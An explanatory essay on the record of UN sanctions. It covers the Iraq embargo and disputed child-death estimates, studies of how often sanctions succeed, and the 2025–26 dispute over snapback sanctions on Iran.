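In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell some oil to pay for food and medicine, but Saddam rejected the terms as an infringement of Iraq's sovereignty. The Council made a better offer in resolution 986 of April 1995. The two sides took more than a year to agree on the details, and exports under the Oil-for-Food Programme began in December 1996.

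Iraq chose the buyers of its oil and the suppliers of its imports, but the buyers paid into an account the UN controlled. Most of the money paid for humanitarian goods, and much of the rest went to victims of the invasion of Kuwait. The Iraqi government distributed the goods in the centre and south of the country. In the three northern Kurdish provinces, which Saddam's army had left, the UN ran the programme with the local authorities, according to MERIP's *UNICEF Establishes Blame in Iraq* (1999). The Council at first limited oil sales to $2 billion every six months, but raised the limit in 1998 and abolished it in 1999.

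### Did half a million children die?

The first large survey, in August and September 1991, used mostly Jordanian interviewers who worked independently of the Iraqi government. It found that deaths of children under five had risen from 43 per 1,000 births before the war to 128 in the first eight months of 1991. That suggested 46,900 extra child deaths. But those months included the bombing, two uprisings and the flight of many Kurds, so the survey is weak evidence of the sanctions' effect.

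The figure of half a million child deaths first came from a 1995 survey of Baghdad by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, with interviewers supplied by the Iraqi government. Spagat (2010), in *Truth and death in Iraq under sanctions*, reports that the survey put child mortality at 41 per 1,000 before the sanctions and 198 afterwards. Two of the researchers, Sarah Zaidi and Mary Smith Fawzi, applied the Baghdad rates to the whole country, attributed the entire increase to sanctions, and arrived at 567,000 deaths. In 1996 a television interviewer asked Albright, then the US ambassador to the UN, whether the price was worth it when half a million children had died. She said it was, and later regretted not challenging the figure.

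In 1996 Zaidi went back to Baghdad with foreign supervisors and Jordanian interviewers, and revisited 20 of the 64 clusters of households. Her teams confirmed only nine of the deaths reported in 1995 and could not confirm another 65. The new interviews implied a death rate of 38 per 1,000, lower than the 1995 survey had given for the years before the sanctions. In 1997 she interviewed 26 of the mothers again. Nine returned to their original account, and thirteen stood by what they had said in 1996. Few people noticed the partial retraction she published that year, which suggested that the true rate lay between the 1995 and 1996 results.

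In 1999 a much larger survey seemed to confirm the original claim. UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, supervised the work directly in the Kurdish north, but in the centre and south it worked with Saddam's government, which again provided the interviewers. *Sanctions and childhood mortality in Iraq* (Ali and Shah, 2000) analysed the results. Child mortality had risen in the centre and south from 56 per 1,000 in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s, while in the north it had fallen from 80 to 72.

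UNICEF calculated that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as fast as it had in the 1980s. This estimate could not separate the effect of sanctions from the effects of the war and the uprisings, but campaigners often attributed all the deaths to sanctions.

The contrast between the regions was a warning sign because both were under the same embargo. Ali and Shah thought the north had received more food and resources. But UNICEF had said in 1999 that the Oil-for-Food Programme was too recent to explain the difference, as MERIP noted at the time.

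After the invasion, researchers found a 1997 Iraqi census with some data on child deaths. In 2005 a working group for the UN's inquiry into Oil-for-Food used it to question whether mortality had jumped, and suggested that the government might have tampered with the UNICEF survey. The census data were poor, and the researchers who had analysed the survey rejected the criticism. Dyson (2006) still concluded in *Child mortality in Iraq since 1990* that mortality had risen sharply.

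New household surveys changed Dyson's mind. The organisers of the first, in 2004, thought mothers were leaving out many deaths, so they interviewed every household again, but the child death rates remained low. UNICEF and the new Iraqi government carried out another survey in 2006. By the time of *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (2009), Dyson had concluded that neither survey showed a sharp rise in child deaths in the early 1990s. A third survey, in 2011, also showed no such rise.

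Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) compared the three surveys in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*. All three give a child mortality rate of about 40 per 1,000 for 1995 to 2000, with only a slight increase in 1991. They concluded that Saddam's government had rigged the 1999 survey to get the sanctions lifted, either by pressuring interviewers or by changing the data afterwards. The UN had quietly corrected its own estimates in 2009, raising its figure for Iraqi life expectancy in 2000–05 from 57 years to 70.

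Spagat compares the 1999 results with those of another survey, published in 2008. In the north, which Saddam did not control, they are similar, at 68 and 78 deaths per 1,000. In the centre and south, the 1999 survey gives 130 and the later one 56. If mothers interviewed years later forgot deaths or preferred not to mention them, the figures should be lower in every region, not only in the centre and south.

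Dyson and Cetorelli call the deception "beyond doubt". That is a little strong, since nobody has produced a confession or an altered questionnaire, but it is hard to think of another explanation for this pattern. The campaign group GICJ rejects their study. In *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, it recalls that Iraqis held funeral processions for children almost daily. Those processions are weak evidence. An Iraqi doctor told a journalist after the invasion that his hospital had orders to store children's bodies until there were enough for a mass funeral, where officials blamed the sanctions.

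Supporters of the invasion also used the inflated figure. In 2010 Tony Blair told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that child mortality had fallen from 130 per 1,000 to 40, and credited Saddam's removal.

### The harm that remains

Before the war Iraq had imported roughly 70 per cent of its food and paid for it with oil. The embargo took away most of that income just after bombing had badly damaged the country's power stations, waterworks and sewers. It also made the parts to repair them harder to buy. Prices soared, and a teacher's monthly salary fell in value to a few dollars. Government rations probably prevented a famine.

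*Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites an Iraqi health ministry estimate that health funding fell by 90 per cent during the 1990s. It also describes malnutrition among young children, shortages of medicine and disease from dirty water. The UN inquiry that doubted the death toll still found that Iraq had suffered a "serious and deteriorating food crisis" before Oil-for-Food began, and that the programme probably reduced deaths from malnutrition. Some children therefore probably died because relief came so late, though no survey can establish how many.

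The blame for Iraq's suffering is hard to divide between Saddam and the sanctions. Saddam rejected the first offer of oil sales and was slow to accept the second. Iraq's progress on child mortality had slowed in the early 1980s, during its war with Iran, and did not pick up after the sanctions ended. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that sanctions were a very small part of the disasters Saddam brought on Iraq. That may be fair for child mortality, but it is little help in assessing the loss of jobs, savings and schooling.

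Some of the harm came from how the Council's members ran the embargo. Any member of the sanctions committee could put a contract on hold indefinitely. In *Invisible War* (2010), the American philosopher Joy Gordon found that the United States imposed most of the holds, sometimes with British support. By mid-2002 the holds covered goods worth more than $5 billion, including water and electrical equipment. The usual reason was that Iraq might put the goods to military use. In early 2001 the United States was blocking children's vaccines on the grounds that they contained live cultures, but it relented after the press reported it. In May 2002 the Council reversed the procedure so that civilian goods went through unless they were on a list of items needing review.

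### Kickbacks and smuggling

The committee was much less strict about money. From 2000 Iraq demanded a secret surcharge of ten to thirty cents a barrel on most of the oil it sold. It also made suppliers of humanitarian goods pay back about ten per cent of the contract price, often disguised as a fee for "after-sales service". The suppliers could raise their prices to cover the fee, so money meant for Iraqi civilians went to Saddam. Kickbacks were paid on contracts held by more than 2,200 companies. Gordon notes that UN staff warned the committee about suspicious prices in dozens of contracts, but that no member blocked any of them for that reason.

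Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, led the UN's inquiry. In September 2005 the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme* put Iraq's income from surcharges and kickbacks at about $1.8 billion, and the value of the oil it smuggled outside the programme at $10.99 billion. Much of the smuggled oil went to Jordan and Turkey, both friends of the United States, and Council members had known about the trade for years.

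The inquiry criticised Secretary-General Kofi Annan for failing to supervise the programme's director, Benon Sevan. It also blamed the Council, which had never clearly defined who was responsible for what and had kept many administrative decisions for its committee. As a result, neither the Council nor the UN's officials had overall control of a programme with more than $100 billion in transactions.

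### Did the sanctions disarm Iraq?

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group spent more than a year looking for weapons and questioning captured officials. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the first section of the group's 2004 Duelfer report, concluded that Iraq's weapons capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991". Saddam had ended the nuclear programme that year, and the group found no credible sign that he had made chemical weapons since. He gave up his biological programme around the end of 1995, when the economy was at its weakest and discovery would have ruined his chances of getting the sanctions lifted.

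Saddam Hussein's main goal since 1991 had been to end the sanctions. Salon (2004) quotes an American official who helped compile the report on Iraq's weapons as saying the sanctions had been effective in persuading him to disarm. The evidence about his motives comes largely from prisoners who feared prosecution, but it fits what the weapons searchers found in Iraq.

George Lopez and David Cortright, two American scholars of sanctions, made the fullest case for the embargo in a 2004 article, *Containing Iraq: Sanctions Worked*. They argued that the embargo had pushed Iraq to accept inspections, kept most of its oil money from the army and stopped it from buying what it needed to rebuild its weapons. Without import controls, Iraq could have replaced any factories that inspectors destroyed.

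This is a good argument for inspections, an arms embargo and control of Iraq's oil revenue. It is a weaker argument for banning ordinary trade for more than a decade, because Iraq had destroyed most of its weapons within months. Defenders of the ban can reply that Saddam gave up the biological programme only after five years of economic pressure and that, according to the Duelfer report, he meant to rearm once sanctions ended.

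But the pressure was already fading. According to the report, Oil-for-Food was a turning point that rescued the economy from "terminal decline", and by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice. The Council could not easily help civilians without also strengthening the government that controlled their rations.

### Targeted sanctions and the exemption for aid

The Council has not imposed a new comprehensive embargo since 1994, although its later measures against North Korea came close. From 1998 Switzerland, Germany and Sweden brought together diplomats, bankers and researchers to work out how to design and enforce targeted sanctions. When the Council ended the trade embargo on Iraq, it kept restrictions on arms and targeted the assets of Saddam and his senior officials.

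Targeted sanctions can still hurt people who are not on any list. An aid agency may have to pay a tax or port fee to a ministry run by a listed person, and banks often refuse to transfer any money to such a country. The Council made exceptions for aid to Somalia in 2010 and Afghanistan in 2021, then made a general exception for aid in resolution 2664 in December 2022. Ireland and the United States drafted the resolution, and fourteen members voted for it. India abstained because it feared that terrorist groups would abuse the exception.

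Under resolution 2664, UN agencies and many other humanitarian organisations do not breach a UN asset freeze when they provide the money, goods or services needed for aid or basic human needs. They no longer have to ask a committee first. For the sanctions on al-Qaida and Islamic State, the Council limited this exemption to two years, then made it permanent in December 2024. The exemption covers only asset freezes, not bans on trade, so an agency that wants to ship restricted equipment to North Korea still needs permission. Governments do not have to apply it to their own sanctions, though the United States and the European Union have adopted similar exceptions.

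Those national sanctions may now do more harm than the UN's. In *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (The Lancet Global Health, 2025), Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021, allowing for differences such as income, schooling and war. They estimated that US or EU sanctions without a parallel UN regime were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year (plausible range 368,000 to 761,000) in the decade to 2021. They found no statistically significant effect for UN sanctions in any age group.

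They warn against reading this as proof that UN sanctions are harmless, since the data are also compatible with a substantial effect. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, a 2023 review, cites earlier cross-country research finding that both UN and US sanctions considerably reduced life expectancy. The 2025 study also groups together very different UN measures, from bans on arms sales to the embargo on Iraq. It uses the UN's estimates of child mortality, which no longer show a large rise in Iraq in the 1990s, so the Iraq embargo, the harshest UN embargo of the period, probably adds little to the result.

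## How often do UN sanctions work?

UN sanctions make a government or armed group change its behaviour in only about one case in ten, according to the main study of them. They succeed in limiting what the target can do, or in sending a message about its conduct, roughly a quarter of the time. Studies of all kinds of sanctions, using the same list of cases, have put the success rate as high as a third and as low as one in twenty, mostly because researchers disagree about what counts as success.

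### Coerce, constrain or signal

United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017) distinguishes three aims of sanctions: to coerce a target into changing its behaviour, to constrain it from doing something forbidden, and to signal that it has violated an international norm. One measure can serve all three. If the Council freezes the assets of a man who funds a terrorist group, he may stop, the group may have less to spend, and others may be deterred from doing the same. According to *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, some people on the Council's terrorism lists felt no shame because they believed in their cause, but their neighbours shunned them.

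Thomas Biersteker also helped lead the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials that worked from 2009 to 2016, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases*. He, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho published its results in the 2016 book *Targeted Sanctions*. The group studied all 23 sets of targeted sanctions that the Council imposed on countries between 1991 and 2014 and split them into 63 episodes, according to the institute. This let the researchers follow changes in the measures and their purpose instead of giving a single verdict on a decade of sanctions. Liberia accounts for at least four of the episodes.

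The researchers judged how far the Council had achieved each aim in each episode and how much the sanctions had contributed. They found that sanctions were effective at coercing 10 per cent of the time and at constraining or signalling 27 per cent of the time. Ten per cent of 63 episodes is about six, so judging two cases differently would noticeably change the rate for coercion.

### A third, or one in twenty?

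The best-known sanctions dataset covers those imposed by any country or organisation, most often the United States. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) examined 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Some had several targets or aims, which brought the total to 204 observations. The researchers scored each observation from 1 to 4 for how far those imposing the sanctions got what they wanted, and again from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions helped. They multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success. By this standard, 70 of the 204 (34 per cent) succeeded.

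A score of 9 means only that the sanctions helped substantially towards a goal that was partly met. A good outcome can still count as a failure if the sanctions score low for their contribution. Haiti's military rulers left power in 1994, which earned the full 4 points for the result, but Hufbauer and his colleagues gave the sanctions only 1 point for their contribution because the sanctions had driven desperate migrants towards the United States. The overall score was therefore 4. The sanctions on Iraq scored 9 for limiting its military power, 2 for getting it out of Kuwait and 1 for removing Saddam Hussein, an American aim that the Council never adopted.

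The American political scientist Robert Pape had challenged an earlier edition, which listed 115 cases and 40 successes. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) asked whether sanctions could achieve major political goals without force. He counted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the concession followed the sanctions or the threat of them, and nothing else explained it better. Of the 40 claimed successes, he attributed 18 to force, found no real concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes and judged three unclear. That left five successes out of 115 cases, or about 4 per cent.

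None of those five involved the UN. The only UN sanctions among the 40 were those on Southern Rhodesia, whose white government gave up power in December 1979. Hufbauer and his colleagues score that case at 12, but Pape credits the guerrilla war. He points out that the economy shrank by 5 per cent in the first year of sanctions, then grew by almost 8 per cent a year from 1967 to 1974. By his figures, the guerrilla force grew from fewer than 100 in the early 1970s to 50,000 in late 1979, with Soviet and Chinese help and bases in Mozambique. By 1977 the government was calling up white men aged 25 to 33 for 190 days a year, which left farms and businesses short of workers.

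Pape is persuasive about the first ten years. After that, the effects of the war and the sanctions are harder to separate. Mozambique had been a Portuguese colony that helped Rhodesia evade the embargo. After independence in 1975 it sheltered the guerrillas, and in 1976 it closed the border and began enforcing the UN sanctions, so military and economic pressure on Rhodesia increased at the same time. The outcome is a victory for force under Pape's rules, but Hufbauer's count it as a success for sanctions if they contributed substantially.

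They also disagree about the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France had sent troops into Egypt, and the United States refused Britain the dollars it needed to buy oil. Both countries accepted a ceasefire on the same day. Hufbauer and his colleagues again give the sanctions a score of 12, but Pape thinks Britain and France gave way because of Soviet nuclear threats. He cites a secret telegram in which the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, told President Eisenhower that he had accepted because of the danger of a major war, and did not mention money. The telegram is useful evidence, but Eden may not have wanted to admit to the man who had just refused him dollars that the refusal had worked.

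Pape's method has its own bias, because he checked the claimed successes for mistakes but did not look for overlooked successes among the failures. His corrections could therefore only lower the success rate. He also concluded that 30 of the 115 cases did not belong in the dataset. His five successes make up 6 per cent of the remaining 85 cases, or 9 per cent if the three unclear cases count as successes. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, defended the original findings in 1998, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

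Pape also refused to count constraint or signalling as success, arguing that sanctions could never fail if hurting the target were enough. The warning is fair, but the consortium set a higher standard than that, since it judged most attempts to constrain or signal ineffective. Pape's test is the right one when the Council hopes sanctions will make a war unnecessary, but it is less useful when the Council combines them with mediation, peacekeepers or a threat of force, as it nearly always does.

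Many of Hufbauer's cases concern a large country seeking a small favour from a friendly one, whereas the Council usually deals with wars. The difference between the consortium's 10 per cent and Hufbauer's 34 per cent is therefore not evidence that UN sanctions work only a third as well as other kinds.

### Threats that leave no sanctions to count

Selection effects also distort all these rates, because the cases that researchers can see differ from the ones they can't. Suppose the Council threatens ten governments with sanctions and six give in. It then sanctions the four most stubborn, and one complies. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 25 per cent, although the pressure worked on seven of the ten governments.

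Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that threats work better than sanctions, because a government that expects to give in has reason to do so before sanctions damage it. They report that the threat of sanctions helped persuade President Saleh of Yemen to step down in 2012 and President Kiir of South Sudan to sign a peace agreement in 2015. The South Sudan example is weaker than it looks, since heavy fighting returned to the capital less than a year later. Hufbauer's dataset includes some threats, such as one against Ecuador after a coup in 2000, but it may miss private warnings that work quickly and never become public.

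The veto biases the sample in the other direction. Governments with a close ally among the permanent members would be well placed to resist UN sanctions, but they can often escape them. The Council's targets are therefore stubborn but also lack powerful allies. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the true effect of the Council's pressure could be higher or lower than the published rates suggest.

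### Armed groups and arms embargoes

Many of the Council's targets since 1990 have been rebel groups, which are difficult to coerce. The Peace Science Digest, which summarises research on conflict, notes that some have secret leaders, little need for foreign allies and few links to world trade. Complying can also be dangerous, because a rebel who disarms may be killed.

Angola is a good example of how sanctions can succeed by constraining a target they fail to coerce. The Council banned sales of arms and fuel to the rebel movement UNITA in 1993, and in 1998 it banned trade in the uncertified diamonds that paid for UNITA's war. UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, kept fighting. In 2000 UN investigators publicly accused the presidents of Togo and Burkina Faso of helping him break the embargo, which made such help riskier. Government troops killed Savimbi in February 2002, and the war ended six weeks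 later. Hufbauer and colleagues give these sanctions a score of 12. Under Pape's rules, the army would get the credit, although the sanctions had made it harder for UNITA to buy fuel and weapons.

Early results from the consortium suggested that bans on commodities such as diamonds were highly effective, while arms embargoes did little on their own, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Watson panel evaluates U.N. sanctions* (2013). The commodity bans mostly concerned a few African wars that also involved peacekeepers or foreign troops, so the bans may be credited with what those forces achieved. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) rates arms embargoes in civil wars more favourably, though it puts the overall success rate of sanctions at only about 30 per cent. Both findings could be right, because an embargo can reduce the fighting without securing what the Council demanded.

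Some researchers have recently studied whether sanctions make armed groups and governments more violent towards civilians. In *Targeted Sanctions, Resource Substitution, and Violence against Civilians*, Urtuzuastigui and Koren (2024) matched UN sanctions on armed groups in Africa with records of local attacks and maps of farmland. They argue that a group that loses its usual income may seize crops instead and attack the people who grow them. They tested this by comparing the violence with monthly changes in cash crops, which is better evidence than a comparison of whole countries. But the Council tends to sanction groups that are already brutal, so it is hard to know how violent they would have been without sanctions.

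Jadoon and Early (2024), in *Embargoes, weapons, and violence*, similarly argue that a government's army may rely more on repressing civilians to hold off its opponents when it can't import weapons. They expect this effect to be weaker where the government can still buy from suppliers that ignore the embargo. If so, an embargo may do the most harm to civilians where it is best enforced. Their argument applies to arms embargoes in general, not only the UN's.

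Neither study gives a new success rate for UN sanctions. The consortium's rates stop at 2014, and the institute planned to update the database in 2025–26.

### What goes with success

The evidence is strongest that sanctions work better when the demand is limited. In Hufbauer's dataset, they succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the aim was modest, compared with 31 per cent when it was to change a regime and 21 per cent when it was to stop a minor military adventure. Even Pape thought sanctions most likely to work on minor issues. In 1997 he wrote that an oil boycott could plausibly make Libya surrender the Lockerbie suspects. Libya surrendered them two years later, although the Council had never banned its oil exports. Biersteker and van Bergeijk also list the surrender of suspects among the narrow demands that leave a government room to manoeuvre.

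Sanctions also seem to work better when neighbours and large trading partners enforce them. Another country gave the target significant economic or military help in 23 per cent of the failures in Hufbauer's study but only 11 per cent of the successes. Rhodesia, for example, coped for a decade with help from South Africa and Portugal. The number of countries taking part mattered less. Average international cooperation was the same in successes and failures, though it was higher in successes when the demand was major.

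Researchers disagree about whether harsher sanctions work better. Hufbauer and his colleagues found that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of its national income, compared with 1.6 per cent for failed ones. They left out Iraq because its losses were so extreme. Pape recoded an earlier edition of their study and found no statistically significant link between a target's losses and success. He argues that nationalism makes people willing to suffer, and that rulers can shift the losses onto their opponents or the poor.

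The evidence on combining sanctions with other measures is also mixed. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that coercion works more often alongside referrals to international courts, sanctions by regional organisations or schemes to certify diamonds and other resources. But Hufbauer and his colleagues found covert or military action in 31 per cent of successes and 34 per cent of failures. Such action was much more common in successes than in failures only when the aim was to weaken a country's military. Governments tend to add force when sanctions are failing, which makes the combination look less effective than it is.

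These patterns are useful as rules of thumb, but the statistical evidence for them is weak. Drury (1998) reanalysed Hufbauer's earlier data in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* and found that most of the relationships behind Hufbauer's policy advice were not statistically significant. In their 2007 edition, Hufbauer and his colleagues acknowledge that several factors they still consider important are not statistically significant either. The consortium recorded more than 280 variables for each episode, according to *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions*, an early summary of the project. With only about six successes at coercion, chance alone would make some of those variables look important.

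Successful sanctions in Hufbauer's dataset lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4. He and his colleagues advise governments to impose severe measures at once instead of tightening them gradually. That may be good advice, but the averages are weak evidence for it. Governments usually lift sanctions when they succeed and leave them in place when they fail, so failed sanctions would last longer even if gradual tightening worked just as well.

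## What became of the UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea?

From 2006 the Council, with the votes of all five permanent members, used sanctions to try to stop Iran and North Korea from building nuclear weapons. As of 2026, the sanctions on North Korea are still legally in force. Western governments say the sanctions on Iran are too, while Russia and China say they have lapsed. But Russia has been buying arms from North Korea, and vetoes have left the Council without experts to monitor either country.

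### Six resolutions and a nuclear deal

In 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a plant to enrich uranium. Iran said it wanted only fuel for power stations, most of which need uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while a bomb needs about 90 per cent. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran had to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material, but it had hidden some of its work. In February 2006 the agency's 35-nation board reported Iran to the Council.

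That July, in resolution 1696, the Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. Iran refused, and in December the Council imposed its first sanctions in resolution 1737. It banned sales of sensitive nuclear and missile equipment to Iran, froze the assets of listed people and firms, and set up a sanctions committee, known as the 1737 Committee. The Council banned Iranian arms exports in 2007 (resolution 1747) and added travel bans in March 2008 (resolution 1803). Resolution 1835, later that year, only repeated the earlier demands.

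Resolution 1929 of June 2010 was the harshest of the six. The Council banned sales of tanks, warplanes and other heavy weapons to Iran, barred Iran from working on ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, and created a panel of experts. Brazil and Turkey, which had just negotiated their own nuclear fuel deal with Iran, voted against the resolution. Russia and China voted for all six.

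The Council never banned Iran's oil exports. The United States and the European Union targeted them with their own sanctions in 2012, and Iran's sales roughly halved. It is therefore hard to say how much the UN sanctions contributed to the nuclear deal that followed.

Iran agreed to that deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with the five permanent members, Germany and the EU. It agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to accept closer inspection. In resolution 2231 the Council endorsed the deal and promised to end the six earlier resolutions once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps. The IAEA did so in January 2016. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

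### How snapback turns the veto round

Western governments worried that if Iran cheated after the Council had lifted the sanctions, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring them back. The negotiators therefore wrote a procedure called snapback into resolution 2231:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant. It doesn't need anyone's approval.
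2. A 30-day period begins. If no Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on that resolution before the 30 days are up.
4. If the resolution passes, the sanctions stay lifted. If it fails, all six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

If Britain wanted the sanctions back and Russia did not, Britain would ordinarily need nine votes for a draft restoring them, and Russia could veto it. Under snapback, Russia would need nine votes for a draft keeping the sanctions lifted, and Britain could veto that. Russia and China accepted this "reverse veto" in 2015, giving up in advance their power to protect Iran from these sanctions.

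### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the deal's limits. A year later Iran began to exceed them.

In August 2020 the UN restrictions on arms sales to Iran were about to expire. An American draft to extend them won only two votes, from the United States and the Dominican Republic. The Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, then notified the Council that Iran was in breach of the deal and claimed to have started snapback. He argued that the United States could still do this because Resolution 2231 names it as a participant and the Council had never amended the resolution.

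Thirteen of the other fourteen members, including Britain and France, rejected the notice because the United States had announced in 2018 that it was ending its participation. Indonesia's ambassador, then the Council's president, declined to take the matter further. In September the United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but almost every other government ignored it. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

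Pompeo had a respectable textual argument. But snapback is automatic only if other governments accept that the state that triggered it was entitled to do so, because they have to enforce the sanctions.

### The votes of September 2025

By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its duty to account for nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iranian enrichment plants. At the end of the month Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, complaining that it had not condemned the attacks.

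Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal, but they would lose snapback when resolution 2231 expired in October, so they had to start the 30 days by mid-September. They notified the Council on 28 August and offered to delay the sanctions by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on how inspections might resume, but the Europeans did not think this was enough.

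CGTN's *UN Security Council fails to extend Iran sanctions relief* (2025) reports that South Korea, which held the Council presidency in September, put forward the required draft resolution. On 19 September, four members voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it failed without a veto.

A week later Russia and China sought more time with a draft that would have extended the deal and resolution 2231 until April 2026 (Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). The draft also failed. Only Algeria and Pakistan joined them in supporting it (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*), while Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia voted with the Western members. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told reporters afterwards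 that the United States had attacked during negotiations and that Iran had no reason to trust it (United Nations' *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE*).

The 30 days ended at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September.

### Did the sanctions return or lapse?

Britain, France, Germany and the United States say the sanctions returned that evening. Three participants in the deal had given notice and the Council had not voted to keep the sanctions lifted, which was all that resolution 2231 required. The resolution was to expire on 18 October only if the old sanctions had not already returned, so on this view the expiry date no longer applied.

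Iran, Russia and China say the European notice was void, so resolution 2231 expired on schedule and ended every remaining restriction. They argue that the three European governments had already broken the deal by failing to protect trade with Iran from American sanctions and by keeping European sanctions they had promised to lift in October 2023. In March 2026 Russia's representative told the Council that these governments had "stripped themselves of the right" to use snapback, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. This argument has some support in the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia, in which the court said that a party that does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship. Iran and its supporters also complain that the Europeans did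 not complete the deal's procedure for settling disputes.

The Western argument is stronger on the text. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedure, so they are not obliged to. It also lets a state complain if it believes there has been a serious breach, and does not require that state to have kept all its own promises. The Russian argument is better as a point about fairness, because the United States abandoned the deal before Iran violated it. But in 1971 the Court was explaining why the General Assembly could end South Africa's mandate. Nobody has tested whether the same principle can stop a procedure that the Council set in a binding decision.

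No court seems likely to settle the question, so governments have decided it for themselves. The EU restored its sanctions within two days. Turkey, which had voted against the 2010 resolution, froze the assets of listed Iranians that week. Russia and China object to any Council meeting on the subject, but they cannot veto one because the agenda is a procedural matter. In March 2026 eleven members voted to hold a meeting, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Liberia's delegate said his vote reflected respect for the Charter and the Council's decisions rather than political alignment.

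### A committee without a chair

Russia and China had more success in obstructing the 1737 Committee. Council members appoint committee chairs by consensus and usually agree on all the posts together. Russia and China would not accept a chair for a committee that, in their view, no longer existed, and the dispute held up the other appointments too. Pakistan suggested dealing with the Iran committee separately. According to the headline of Massoud (2026), *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, the deadlock had lasted a record eight months by August 2026. That was three months longer than the 2025 delay.

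The panel of experts had also returned with the sanctions, but only until 26 September 2026. In April the UN secretariat proposed eight people to serve on it. Diplomats told The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that China and Russia had rejected all eight, so the panel never started work.

Meanwhile, Israel and the United States had gone to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* points out that the board "shall report" non-compliance under the agency's statute, but had put this off three times since finding Iran non-compliant in June 2025.

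Iran's foreign ministry replied that any non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). The attacks can't explain the board's original finding, which concerned traces of uranium at undeclared sites and was made the day before the first attack. They are a better explanation for the lack of access since then, although they did not release Iran from its duty to account for the material.

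That material includes 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, by the agency's estimate from before the June 2025 attacks. It would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but has not been able to check.

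The Council had agreed in resolution 1887 of 2009 to decide whether such cases of non-compliance were threats to the peace (*NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026)). But Russia and China could veto any new measures. Ali Vaez of Crisis Group told AFP that the IAEA board's referral of Iran was "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)).

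### The veto of 17 September 2026

Eight days after the referral, the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the draft. Russia's delegation said the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue when resolution 2231 expired (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

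Jennifer Locetta, the American representative, offered another explanation, that the experts would have exposed banned military cooperation between Iran and its partners. Both motives are plausible. Russia could hardly vote to renew a panel that it said did not exist, and it also had something to hide, since it has used Iranian-designed drones throughout its war in Ukraine. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, later said that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025 (JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*). He gave no evidence, and it would have been the panel's job to check such claims.

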